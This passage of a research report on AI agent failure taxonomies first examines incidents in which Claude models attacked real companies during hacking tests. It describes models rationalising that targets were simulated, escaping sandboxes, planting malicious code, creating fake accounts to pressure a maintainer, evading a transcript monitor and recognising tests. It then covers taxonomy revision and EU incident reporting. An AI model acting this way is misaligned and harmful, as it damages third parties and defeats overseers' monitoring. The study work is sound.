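| Internal research model | Tested the question but misread the results (yellow) | Showed some concern (green) | May have rationalised in order to continue (orange) |
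| Opus 4.7 | Accepted that the target was real but thought it part of the exercise (green) | Showed too little concern (yellow) | Did not check whether it had authorisation (yellow) |

Opus 4.7 has no red or orange ratings, yet Anthropic said in July that this model's intrusion had the most serious impact. The model also described its target as a real company and attacked it anyway. The colours therefore reflect how a model reasoned more than what it did or how much damage followed. The models can't be compared on the last column, because Anthropic rated two of them on interpretability evidence and the third on whether it checked for permission. Anthropic calls the ratings subjective and acknowledges that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

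The reruns give a better reason to treat the models separately. For Opus 4.7, investigators added a registration record showing that the target was an established business, but the model still acted against the real site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. A notice that access wasn't permitted cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read data without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. More evidence that the company was real would not have helped, because the model had already accepted this but had no reason to doubt its permission.

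When investigators rewrote the internal research model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The Opus 4.6 version had tried to leave in much the same situation, but the broken command kept it in the exercise.

### Tests built around the categories

Both behaviours had appeared in Anthropic's earlier reports on its models. Claude Fable 5, for example, had justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical. But having a name for biased reasoning was of little use until someone measured it. The company hadn't tracked it closely or measured it across training runs, and its pre-release tests gave no warning of anything this severe.

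After the incidents, the company built a simulated capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a similar test after its own incident with Mythos 5. The institute's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider across 100 simulated scenarios.

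| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (UK institute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst of these models in both tests. The other figures depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's measure covers more kinds of action, and the model that simulated the environment was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved greatly on Mythos 5, but in Anthropic's test they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the table doesn't show steady improvement from one generation to the next.

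Even the improvement of Anthropic's later models over Mythos 5 may be smaller than it looks. Some of them may behave well partly because they recognise the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the later models wrote about possibly being in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. A model that would never attack a real company could also fail Anthropic's test. In every run where a model caused severe harm, its reasoning correctly described the systems or the people as fake.

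A second set of simulations tested whether models would try to get past the limits of their sandbox in ordinary software work. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as its worst production model across all the replications, but its chart for these simulations shows a higher rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 70%. The problem evidently extends beyond hacking exercises and affects more than one model.

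The company also scored biased reasoning directly, on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. It ran each model 60 times, five times in each of 12 scenarios. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.7, which averaged roughly 4.5, and better than several older models.

Biased reasoning doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 stood out, because Opus 4.7 reasoned at least as badly on this measure but took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often in the capture-the-flag test. Recklessness and ability may each account for some of the difference. If only practical obstacles hold a model back, it becomes more dangerous as it gets better at overcoming them. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, it mainly cited such obstacles, while Opus 5 mainly cited harm or the limits of the task.

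Biased reasoning also affected monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors reads transcripts after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because the model's reasoning described the harm it caused, and it flagged nothing when given the actions alone.

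### The search for a cause in training

Defining biased reasoning also let investigators look for it in training records. An automatic classifier flagged about 2% to 4% of training episodes, depending on the model and training stage. The rates stayed level or fell during training. One would expect them to rise if training rewarded the behaviour, so Anthropic concludes that its training tasks didn't directly encourage it.

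However, the broad category of biased reasoning may have hidden the relevant cases. In Mythos 5's flagged episodes, the most common form (42.1%) was arguing that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. The form closest to the incident, arguing that nothing was real, made up only 0.5%, so the total could easily stay level while this form changed.

A narrower search for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused on the grounds that its environment was simulated found them in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks that involved operating a computer. Some of those tasks were broken and could not be solved, and the model had tried things like guessing passwords or resetting other people's accounts. The company has since repaired or removed many of these tasks. The environments were in fact simulated during training, which may be how the model came to assume a simulation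 whenever it was unsure.

The best evidence about causes comes from two versions of Mythos 5 that shared the first part of their training. One version received more tasks that were impossible to complete properly than the other did, and on those tasks it was rewarded only for accepting failure.

| Version | Average biased-reasoning score |
| --- | --- |
| Shared starting point | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
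| With more tasks that reward stopping | 2.8 |

Anthropic had early versions of such tasks when it trained Mythos 5. It left them out of the final model's training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them more usable. It now considers this a mistake. In the terms used here, the missing training looks like a contributing factor, because adding it reduces biased reasoning but doesn't eliminate it.

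Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in flawed training tasks also contributed. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a model to cheat, and it attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. This doesn't show how much reward hacking contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

### Was it the test environment or the model?

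The operational explanation is still strong. Anthropic maintains that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, which is hard to dispute. The open connection therefore meets the definition of a root cause for the intrusions, whatever lay behind the models' reasoning. Other faults in the set-up made things worse, including a false statement about internet access, missing limits on scope and a quit command that didn't work. In the reruns, a clear prohibition or a working quit command changed what the models did, which also supports this explanation. If time to prevent a repeat were short, fixing these faults should come before retraining the models.

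But the incident at the UK institute is hard to explain this way. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

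Järviniemi and colleagues recreated that run in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 included, the model continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. When asked directly in the same situations, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

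This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the model. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while the institute put its edits in a summary of past work. Anthropic had already seen a reminder lose more than half its effect within three turns. Developers should therefore not assume that a warning at the start of a long task will still work hours later.

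The institute also gives a reason to think the reasoning was biased rather than just poor. Its researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. All those they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 also used them more often than less capable Claude models did. If the models were just reasoning poorly, they should have made mistakes in both directions, and the more capable model should have made fewer. However, the maintainer was real, and researchers may overlook a bad argument when its conclusion is true.

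The two explanations are compatible. The misconfiguration explains how the models in Anthropic's tests reached real systems, and the two categories help to explain why they carried on once there. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also separates these questions: test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and the model's behaviour needs its own investigation. The main error in the July judgement was to rank the two explanations before anyone had tested how the models responded to better information. However, the operational explanation covers much more of the Opus 4.6 case, where the model repeatedly tried to quit, than of the Mythos 5 case.

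A reader of the public record could easily miss the alignment issues. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". It covers only three organisations and mentions neither biased reasoning nor recklessness. Timing doesn't fully explain the omission, because the entry mentions a temporary halt in training, which Anthropic described in the same August post that named these two alignment issues. The entry also gives the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models were carrying out attacks. Someone who relied on this entry would reasonably conclude that better test environments were all that was needed.

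### Has anyone independent confirmed the categories?

Most of the evidence about the four incidents comes from the company that built the models. It chose the questions, designed the classifiers and used language models to grade most of the results, which its staff could check only in part. Model graders need particular care here because Claude Mythos Preview engaged in motivated mislabelling of transcripts about Claude's own values. However, the company replaced a favourable judgement with a less favourable one, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its interpretation.

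The UK institute's work comes closest to outside confirmation. Its findings support the idea of motivated reasoning in Mythos 5, and the institute found invalid justifications in all the models it checked for them, including some from OpenAI. But it studied a different incident, and its researchers shared and discussed findings with Anthropic during the work.

In September, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gave it access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published its findings, so whether it accepts the two categories is unknown.

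Two other METR publications from the autumn are easy to mistake for the missing report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's August risk report and did not investigate the incidents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that assessment, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. If similar terms apply to the incident investigation, readers may learn whether METR accepts the categories without seeing much of the evidence for its view.

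## How should a taxonomy change as AI systems change?

Anthropic had not closely tracked biased reasoning before its models broke into real systems. Revising a taxonomy can reveal such a failure sooner, but each revision makes earlier counts harder to compare with later ones. Two recent taxonomies of agent failures suggest very different needs for revision. Microsoft added seven categories to its taxonomy in the first 14 months, while Wang and colleagues classify a decade of incidents using the same 12 categories.

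### Microsoft's forecast after a year of testing

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published the first version of its taxonomy in April 2025. According to Microsoft's announcement, the team catalogued failures from tests of the company's own agents, then refined the list with colleagues and outside developers. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 27 failure modes for "current and envisaged future" agents, and much of the list was still a forecast. Ten are "novel", meaning that only agents could have them. The other 17 already affected other AI systems but mattered more in agents.

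The second version followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for it:

- Open-source software for building agents spread quickly. OpenClaw, launched in January 2026, collected more than 336,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and an early audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the standard way to connect models to outside tools, and 2025 brought 99 published vulnerabilities in related software.
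- Agents that operate a computer through its screen moved from research into products.
- The team now had a year of test results from agents in use.

The first three reasons are changes in the systems, and the last is a change in the evidence. The seven additions differ in how new they are. The table's comparisons for trust escalation and session contamination are interpretations, while the others follow Microsoft's descriptions.

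| Added category | Relation to the first version |
| --- | --- |
| Agentic supply chain compromise | New |
| Goal hijacking | Separated from "agent compromise" |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | Close to "agent impersonation" |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | No meaningful precedent |
| Session context contamination | Close to "memory poisoning", but within one session |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A more specific form of "function compromise" |
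| Capability or architecture disclosure | Known from chatbots, but more serious in agents |

Testing supported several of the original forecasts. Testers most consistently exploited human-in-the-loop bypass, where a harmful action goes ahead without meaningful human approval. They also often succeeded by planting harmful content in an agent's memory and by hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, which Bryan and colleagues had called potentially the most significant failure mode. All three are on the list of 17 existing failures.

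Microsoft also reports that testing falsified some predictions, but doesn't name them. The ten "novel" categories are the obvious candidates because none appears among the announcement's main findings. Their absence is weak evidence, though, since testers can't find a failure between agents in a product that has only one agent. It is also hard to falsify a category that only claims a failure could happen. Testing could have clearly falsified a more specific forecast, such as "testers will cause this in at least one in ten multi-agent systems by June 2026". Microsoft describes frequencies as "high" or "very high" without giving the number of tests, so readers can't check even the confirmed forecasts against a rate.

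### Twelve categories at two levels of autonomy

Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records from two public catalogues, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles that included "agent" or "bot", and found 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They then read the sources behind each record and excluded 255 because the system wasn't an agent, it hadn't caused an actual failure, or the failure didn't arise between an agent and the people around it. That left 695 incidents.

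Wang and colleagues screened 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of all those that qualified. None of the 23 needed a new category, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of saturation. But zero out of 23 is compatible with up to about 14% of the missed incidents needing one.

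To build the categories, two researchers described 200 randomly chosen incidents in their own words and grouped the descriptions. The team then revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. It split a category when the incidents in it differed in what the user could have done. For example, "no timely intervention" covers cases where the user sees the problem but has no time to act, and "intervention or handoff failure" covers cases where the user tries to stop the agent and can't. The team merged categories that described the same breakdown from different perspectives. For example, cases where users couldn't tell what an agent could access became part of "boundary violation", because both kinds of case involved an agent going beyond what users thought they had delegated.

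An incident could have more than one label. Two researchers separately coded 139 incidents, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.74 for gradual drift in an agent's behaviour to 0.93 for an agent's confusion about its role.

The team also recorded autonomy. It was low if a person took part in each contribution the system made, and high if the system made decisions and acted on them by itself between points of human involvement. There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones, and all 12 categories appeared in both groups. Three of them show how the form of a failure changed:

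| Category | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary violation (170 low, 91 high) | Asked to make a student's headshot look more professional, an image tool lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes | Asked to find cheap eggs, OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen |
| Intervention or handoff failure (25 low, 17 high) | Replika chatbots continued sexual advances after users had rejected them | An OpenClaw agent kept deleting a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop |
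| No effective repair (22 low, 20 high) | Microsoft's Copilot repeated false accusations against a journalist three days after their removal | Google's Antigravity deleted an entire drive partition, and attempts to recover it largely failed |

At low autonomy, the failure in these cases was something a person saw or read, such as a false statement, which a company can withdraw. At high autonomy, the agent had already changed something outside the conversation, so the repair depended on what it had left intact. For example, a company can't restore a drive without a copy.

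All 12 categories appear at both low and high autonomy, but for two of them this depends on very few incidents. Only 6 of the 60 "No timely intervention" incidents are low autonomy, and only 5 of the 54 incidents of unhealthy dependence on an agent are high autonomy. One of those five is the death of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was on. Coding a few incidents differently could have left either category at only one level.

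### Why did one list grow and the other hold?

Categories tied to a system component may become outdated faster than categories that describe what went wrong for people. Plugins and protocols change every year, but people will always want to be able to stop an agent and undo what it did.

Microsoft's additions partly support this. Three of the seven (supply chain compromise, visual attacks, and MCP and plugin abuse) concern components or interfaces that became much more common after the first version. Attacks of this general kind don't force a change to Wang and colleagues' taxonomy. It classifies an incident in which someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records as "no timely intervention", because no approval step stood between the request and the export. The label would have been the same if the request had arrived through a new kind of plugin.

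The other four additions fit the explanation less well. Goal hijacking, for example, is a finer distinction within an existing category, and disclosure was a known problem in chatbots before agents made it more serious. Microsoft also didn't retire any of the original categories in its announcement, so there is no sign yet that those tied to components are obsolete.

A category named after a component can also last if its definition is flexible enough. CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), an international list for classifying accidents and incidents, has a category called "FUEL". When battery-powered aircraft became common enough to matter, aviation authorities added a note on exhausted batteries to that category instead of creating a new one.

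Breadth probably explains much of the difference. Twelve broad categories can cover more new events than 34 narrow ones, and a category broad enough to include every failure would never need revising. Microsoft's narrow categories also help testers decide what to try. A tester wouldn't know from "boundary violation" to check what an agent does with misleading content on a screen.

The two taxonomies also haven't been tested equally. Microsoft wrote its first version before OpenClaw existed. Wang and colleagues wrote theirs in 2026 using incidents from the whole decade, and revised it until it fitted both levels of autonomy. They acknowledge that this is partly why it has no extra category for high-autonomy incidents. A fairer test would be to build the categories from incidents up to the end of 2023, then apply them unchanged to all later incidents. The corpus already exists, so this would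 take far less work than the original study.

Until someone does that, the safest design uses categories about people for the main counts and puts categories about components on a lower level. Developers could then add "MCP and plugin abuse" as a lower-level category without changing the count of boundary violations.

### New modalities

A new modality, such as speech or video, can require three kinds of change to a taxonomy. If an existing definition covers a new failure and the repair is similar, the taxonomy only needs a new example. If no definition fits, or the closest one would group failures that need different repairs, the taxonomy needs a new category. If raters should now ask a new question about every failure, it needs a new axis.

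Different category names aren't enough to show that the modality matters. AdaMAST's taxonomies for six domains shared only 14% of their categories on average, so lists can differ greatly just because the tasks do. The studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest the following:

| Modality | Already familiar | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images and screens | Bad plans, lost memory, stopping early | Categories for misread screens and missed clicks |
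| Speech | Ignored corrections, forgotten requirements | An axis for timing, and a category for mishearing |
| Video | Invented content | Categories for objects and events that change wrongly over time |
| Robots | Misunderstood instructions | Categories for failed physical actions |
| Groups of agents | Poor coordination, errors that spread | Categories for conflicting incentives and shared environments |

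#### Images and screens

Many failures of screen-based agents have causes that could also arise in agents that only handle text. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 204 failed runs by agents that worked from screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. Human annotators assigned each failure a root cause from five categories with 30 subtypes. In 110 runs (54%), the cause was of this kind, a fault in the agent's reasoning about the task or its control of the work.

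The rest of the list does need to change. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes between misreading the screen, failing to find an operation hidden in a menu, and choosing the right target but clicking in the wrong place. The last is a slip in James Reason's sense. Keeping these categories separate reveals a trade-off that a single category for "visual failures" would have hidden. When the agent kept full screenshots in memory, it misread the screen less often but had more trouble with hidden operations and inaccurate clicks.

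Recording which interface the agent used is also useful. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) compares 80 failed runs by an agent that used the screen with 80 by an agent that typed commands. Missing or poorly specified commands accounted for 93.8% of the command-line agent's failures. The screen-based agent mostly failed while carrying out a sequence of steps (61.3%) or finding the right control (38.7%). The agents used different models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the interface may not explain the whole difference.

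#### Speech

*τ-Voice* (2026) isolates much of what speech adds by examining 43 failed attempts at 20 tasks that an agent passed in text but failed over clear audio. It also examines 48 failed attempts at 19 tasks that the agent passed over clear audio but failed under realistic conditions. Some of its failure categories also occur in text, such as changing the wrong item in an order. Others are specific to calls: mishearing a name that the user spells out, not noticing that the user is speaking, and failing to finish within ten minutes. The agent may have failed a few tasks by chance rather than because of the audio, since an agent can pass a task once in text and fail it the next time.

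A taxonomy could include failures that follow an interruption as examples of existing categories, and record the interruption as the trigger. *EchoChain* (2026) describes two such failures. In its example of "contextual inertia", a user interrupts to say that they avoid caffeine, and the assistant acknowledges this but still recommends a drink with caffeine. In "interruption amnesia", the assistant forgets earlier requirements after the user cuts in. These closely resemble the ignored corrections in Pitre and colleagues' debates and the lost conversation history in MAST.

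*IHBench* (2026) argues that systems fail at resuming a task, such as an insurance claim, after an interruption in qualitatively different ways from how they fail at stopping and listening. That is a good reason to test both, but not to classify forgotten requirements in speech separately from those in text.

A taxonomy that covers spoken systems needs a separate category for timing errors, because a spoken answer can be correct but arrive after a long silence or while the user is still talking. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (2026) draws on public conversations and ten hours of annotated dialogue between people and machines, and sorts errors into those of content and those of timing. Taxonomies for text systems seldom cover timing, although Avižienis and colleagues had already separated content failures from timing failures in 2004.

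#### Video

Models that describe videos can invent things, as text models do, but they can also get the order or movement of events wrong. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of these failures, therefore has one main category for distorted events and another for made-up content. It treats a video's length, genre and audio as conditions that may make a failure worse, because using them as main categories would separate failures with the same structure. Treating modality the same way is a good general rule. If an assistant invents one quotation from a video and another from a document, both failures belong under made-up content, with the type of input recorded in a separate field.

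Models that generate videos need more new categories, because MAST has none for errors such as an object disappearing without reason. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), people looked for physical errors in generated clips. The most common kinds in first-person videos were breakdowns of continuity over time and violations of object permanence, such as unexplained disappearances.

A case usually contains more than one of these errors. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) examined ten cases from each of nine models. It found at least two categories of error in 74 cases, with an average of 2.36 per case, so allowing only one label per case would discard more than half of the labels. Movement without a cause and a wrong physical response were among the three most common errors for eight of the nine models. The models differed mainly in which other errors accompanied these two.

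#### Robots

AI systems that control robots can also fail at physical actions. *Spa-Bench* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and instructions into movement. Its nine categories include not moving at all and choosing the right object but failing to grip it. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) groups failures into misunderstandings and execution failures. Execution failures were common in every model it tested, while misunderstandings varied more. A taxonomy designed for chatbots would cover the misunderstandings but miss the execution failures.

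Robot studies also disagree on how to choose a label. *Spa-Bench* gives each failed run the category that the evaluator judges most directly responsible and records other problems as secondary notes. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses the earliest error in the causal chain. Suppose a robot grips a cup off-centre, drifts from its path and misses the shelf. An evaluator would choose the grip under the second rule but might choose the drift under the first. Two laboratories using the same categories could therefore report different failure counts for the same runs.

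#### Groups of agents

MAST already covers agents that work together for one user. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), poor coordination and spreading errors get worse when the agents belong to different organisations, because no organisation can see the whole chain of events. The paper also adds two categories. Strategic failures occur when agents with conflicting incentives produce a bad collective result, even though each one does its task as specified. Environment failures occur when many agents together damage something they share, such as a market. For example, if every company's purchasing agent places extra orders at the first sign of a shortage, the combined orders can cause one.

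No single agent's trace would contain that failure, so the rater has to classify the group. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) deals with this by giving networks and their governance a separate level, above technical components, operating routines and the conduct of individual agents. In experiments it describes, longer chains of delegation led to more authorisation violations in some hierarchies, even when the agents completed more of their work. A developer who looked only at completed tasks would have thought the longer chains were better.

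None of the 695 incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests, and Wang and colleagues think such cases are the most likely to need a new category. The argument for adding one is therefore good, but it still depends more on analysis and experiments than on recorded incidents. Maintainers of a taxonomy could add a provisional category now and decide whether to keep it once there are real cases.

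### Rules for revising a taxonomy

Each category should have an identifier whose meaning never changes. If maintainers drop a category, they should retire its number too. Otherwise readers can attach the wrong definition to a number, as the study that cited MAST's category 2.4 did. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a taxonomy and safety framework for agents that work on long tasks, numbers its failure categories from FM-01 to FM-21, which makes such confusion less likely.

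Definitions can also change while the name stays much the same. In January 2026, *AgentDoG* defined a failure to validate tool outputs as trusting a tool's results too much or not checking them. By November, *AgentDoG2* had extended the category to information that an agent recalls from memory, but limited it to cases where the agent had an explicit duty to check or could see conflicting evidence. Counts under the two versions therefore aren't directly comparable, and every label should include the version of the taxonomy that the rater used.

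Each version of a taxonomy needs a date and a list of changes. CAST/ICAO's aviation categories open with a table that gives the month of each revision, the category it affected and what changed. A researcher who finds a jump in fuel incidents in early 2018 can see that the instructions for that category changed in December 2017.

A taxonomy also needs a residual category, usually called "other", so that raters don't force new failures into old categories. Someone should check regularly whether "other" is growing and, if it rises from 3% to 8% of an AI company's failures, for example, read those cases and look for a common pattern. Bird strikes were once part of "other" in aviation data. After they got their own category, ICAO's *ECCAIRS Aviation 1.3* (2013) told users they might wish to relabel their older cases.

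The label "other" should mean that no category fits the failure. *OSReward* (2026), a study of screen-based agents, instead uses "others" for failures the agent didn't cause, such as an unrecoverable fault in its environment. Both groups are useful, but they need separate labels so that a rise in outside faults doesn't look like a new kind of agent behaviour. Cases with too little evidence to classify need a third label, such as "unknown".

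Software can help sort the residual cases. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses a model to explain failures in robots' logs, then groups the explanations into categories. The paper checks these against eight failure categories that experts had written for an existing collection of robot videos. A similar check would be sensible before a company lets software name its new categories, since clusters can change with the embedding model.

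A taxonomy should add categories selectively. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau adds one only if people report that kind of event often, or if it is uncommon but important. Its *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* explains that a relatively simple scheme greatly improves the quality of the data. The exception for uncommon but important events matters for AI safety, because a frequency threshold alone would probably exclude covert sabotage.

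When categories change, the maintainers should publish a crosswalk, which maps the old categories to the new ones. Crosswalks are also useful between organisations. In 2026 Microsoft separated "goal hijacking" from "agent compromise", while Cisco used "goal hijacking" for a category that merged prompt injection and jailbreaks. Adding the two companies' counts of goal hijacking would therefore combine different things.

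### Comparing counts across versions

A crosswalk shows where cases should go, but it doesn't show how many will move. To find out, a company can take one sample of failures and label it under both versions. The comparability ratio for each category is then

comparability ratio = cases under the new version / cases under the old version

Suppose a category has 40 cases in one quarter under the old version and 28 under the new one, a ratio of 0.7. In the next quarter, the company uses only the new version and counts 35 cases, equivalent to 35 / 0.7 = 50 under the old one. If the agent did the same amount of work in both quarters, the failure has become 25% more common. Someone who compared 35 with 40 directly would report a 12.5% fall.

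Forty cases are too few for a precise ratio. If all 28 cases were also among the original 40, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.84. The later 35 cases would then be equivalent to between 42 and 63 old ones, even before allowing for chance variation in the later count. If a category makes up 5% of failures, getting even 40 cases takes a sample of about 800 failures.

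Health statisticians have used this method for decades. The United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases for deaths from 1999 onwards. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, compared the causes assigned under both revisions for 1,852,671 deaths from 1996. The final ratios of deaths assigned to a cause under the tenth revision to those under the ninth, in CDC's *Comparability ratio*, range from 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia to 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease. Without an adjustment, influenza and pneumonia deaths would have appeared to drop by about 30% and Alzheimer's deaths to rise by 58%, even if the actual number of deaths from each had not changed.

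The adjustment can remove an apparent trend. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* gives 376 deaths from septicemia in 1999 and an adjusted figure of 379 for 1998. The ratio is about 1.19, so the unadjusted figure for 1998 must have been close to 318. Comparing that with 376 would have suggested an 18% rise in a year.

Pneumonia also shows why a crosswalk isn't enough. It had a matching category in both revisions, but the rules for choosing between several conditions on a death certificate had changed. Under the new rules, coders more often treated pneumonia as a consequence of another illness and selected that illness instead. Rey, Aouba and colleagues (2011), in *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis*, warn that matching up categories often fails when such selection rules change. The same problem arises in a single-label AI taxonomy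 if someone changes the order in which a classifier tests the categories. New categories can also come with new selection rules. COVID-19 arrived with both new codes and an instruction not to attribute deaths from it to pre-existing conditions such as cancer. *COVID-19 as cause of death*, a Dutch study, processed the same certificates in two ways.

A ratio close to 1 doesn't prove that a category stayed the same because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, cases that enter it can offset those that leave. If a revision removes 12 of 40 cases and adds 12 others, the ratio is 1, but 30% of the cases are different and may need a different repair. A company should therefore also report how many cases kept their label.

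Ratios may not apply to smaller groups within the data either. CDC cautions against using its ratios for particular ages, races or sexes, and Rey and colleagues doubt that one country's ratio can replace another's. AI models can differ even more. Beesetty's change in the order of the tests would give the collapse category a ratio of about 0.2 for Neural-Chat but about 0.83 for Claude Sonnet 5. A pooled ratio would be badly wrong for at least one of them, so a company should calculate a separate ratio for each model it wants to compare.

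If nobody labelled a sample twice, a researcher can still look for sudden jumps in the counts. Rey and colleagues found 49 jumps in death rates for 13 causes in six European countries. National statistical offices replied about 44 of them and attributed 42 to changes in how they coded deaths. This method would be less reliable for AI, because a company may release a new model in the same month as a new taxonomy, and a jump could come from either.

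Some of the jumps in East Germany followed a complete change of coding staff. Replacing the model that labels traces is a similar change, so a company should have both the old and the new model label the same sample, even if no definition has changed. If it has kept its traces, it can also have the new model label the whole archive, once people have checked a sample of the new model's labels. It would then need comparability ratios only for older counts whose traces no longer exist and for figures from other organisations.

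## Do failure categories help policymakers understand and act?

Some officials now define AI incidents by what the system did, but there is no direct evidence that this improves their decisions. Under most reporting rules, a company still has to report an incident because of the harm it caused, such as a death or a power grid failure, and it describes the AI system's behaviour later, if at all.

### What companies must report in the EU

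The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under its safety chapter, makers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The code lists nine pieces of information for these reports.

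| Information | When it is due |
| --- | --- |
| Start and end dates | First report |
| The harm and who suffered it | First report |
| The chain of events that led to the incident | First report |
| The model involved | First report |
| Material that shows how the model was involved | First report |
| The company's response | First report |
| What the company recommends that authorities do | First report |
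| A root-cause analysis, including the model's outputs and what contributed to them | Later reports |
| Related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses | Later reports |

After learning that its model was involved in an incident, a company has two days to file a first report for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If resolving it takes three months, the complete root-cause analysis may arrive five months after the event.

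A company usually knows who was harmed before it knows why the model acted as it did, so it makes sense to ask for causes later. But the company can often report the model's outputs on the first day. A careful company would include them in the chain of events, although the Code mentions them only under the root-cause analysis. Combining outputs with causes risks the confusion in SaaStr's list of "issues" after the Replit deletion, which mixed what the agent did with the conditions around it.

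The Code also has no fixed list of behaviours, so companies describe them in their own words. The AI Office can learn a lot from a single report written this way, but someone has to read and categorise all the reports to find out how many involve false statements to users.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, an analyst could mistakenly count an incident with four updates as five incidents.

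Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets a separate duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by what it leads to: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one for general-purpose models and tries to align it with the OECD's work on incidents. The duty was to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027.

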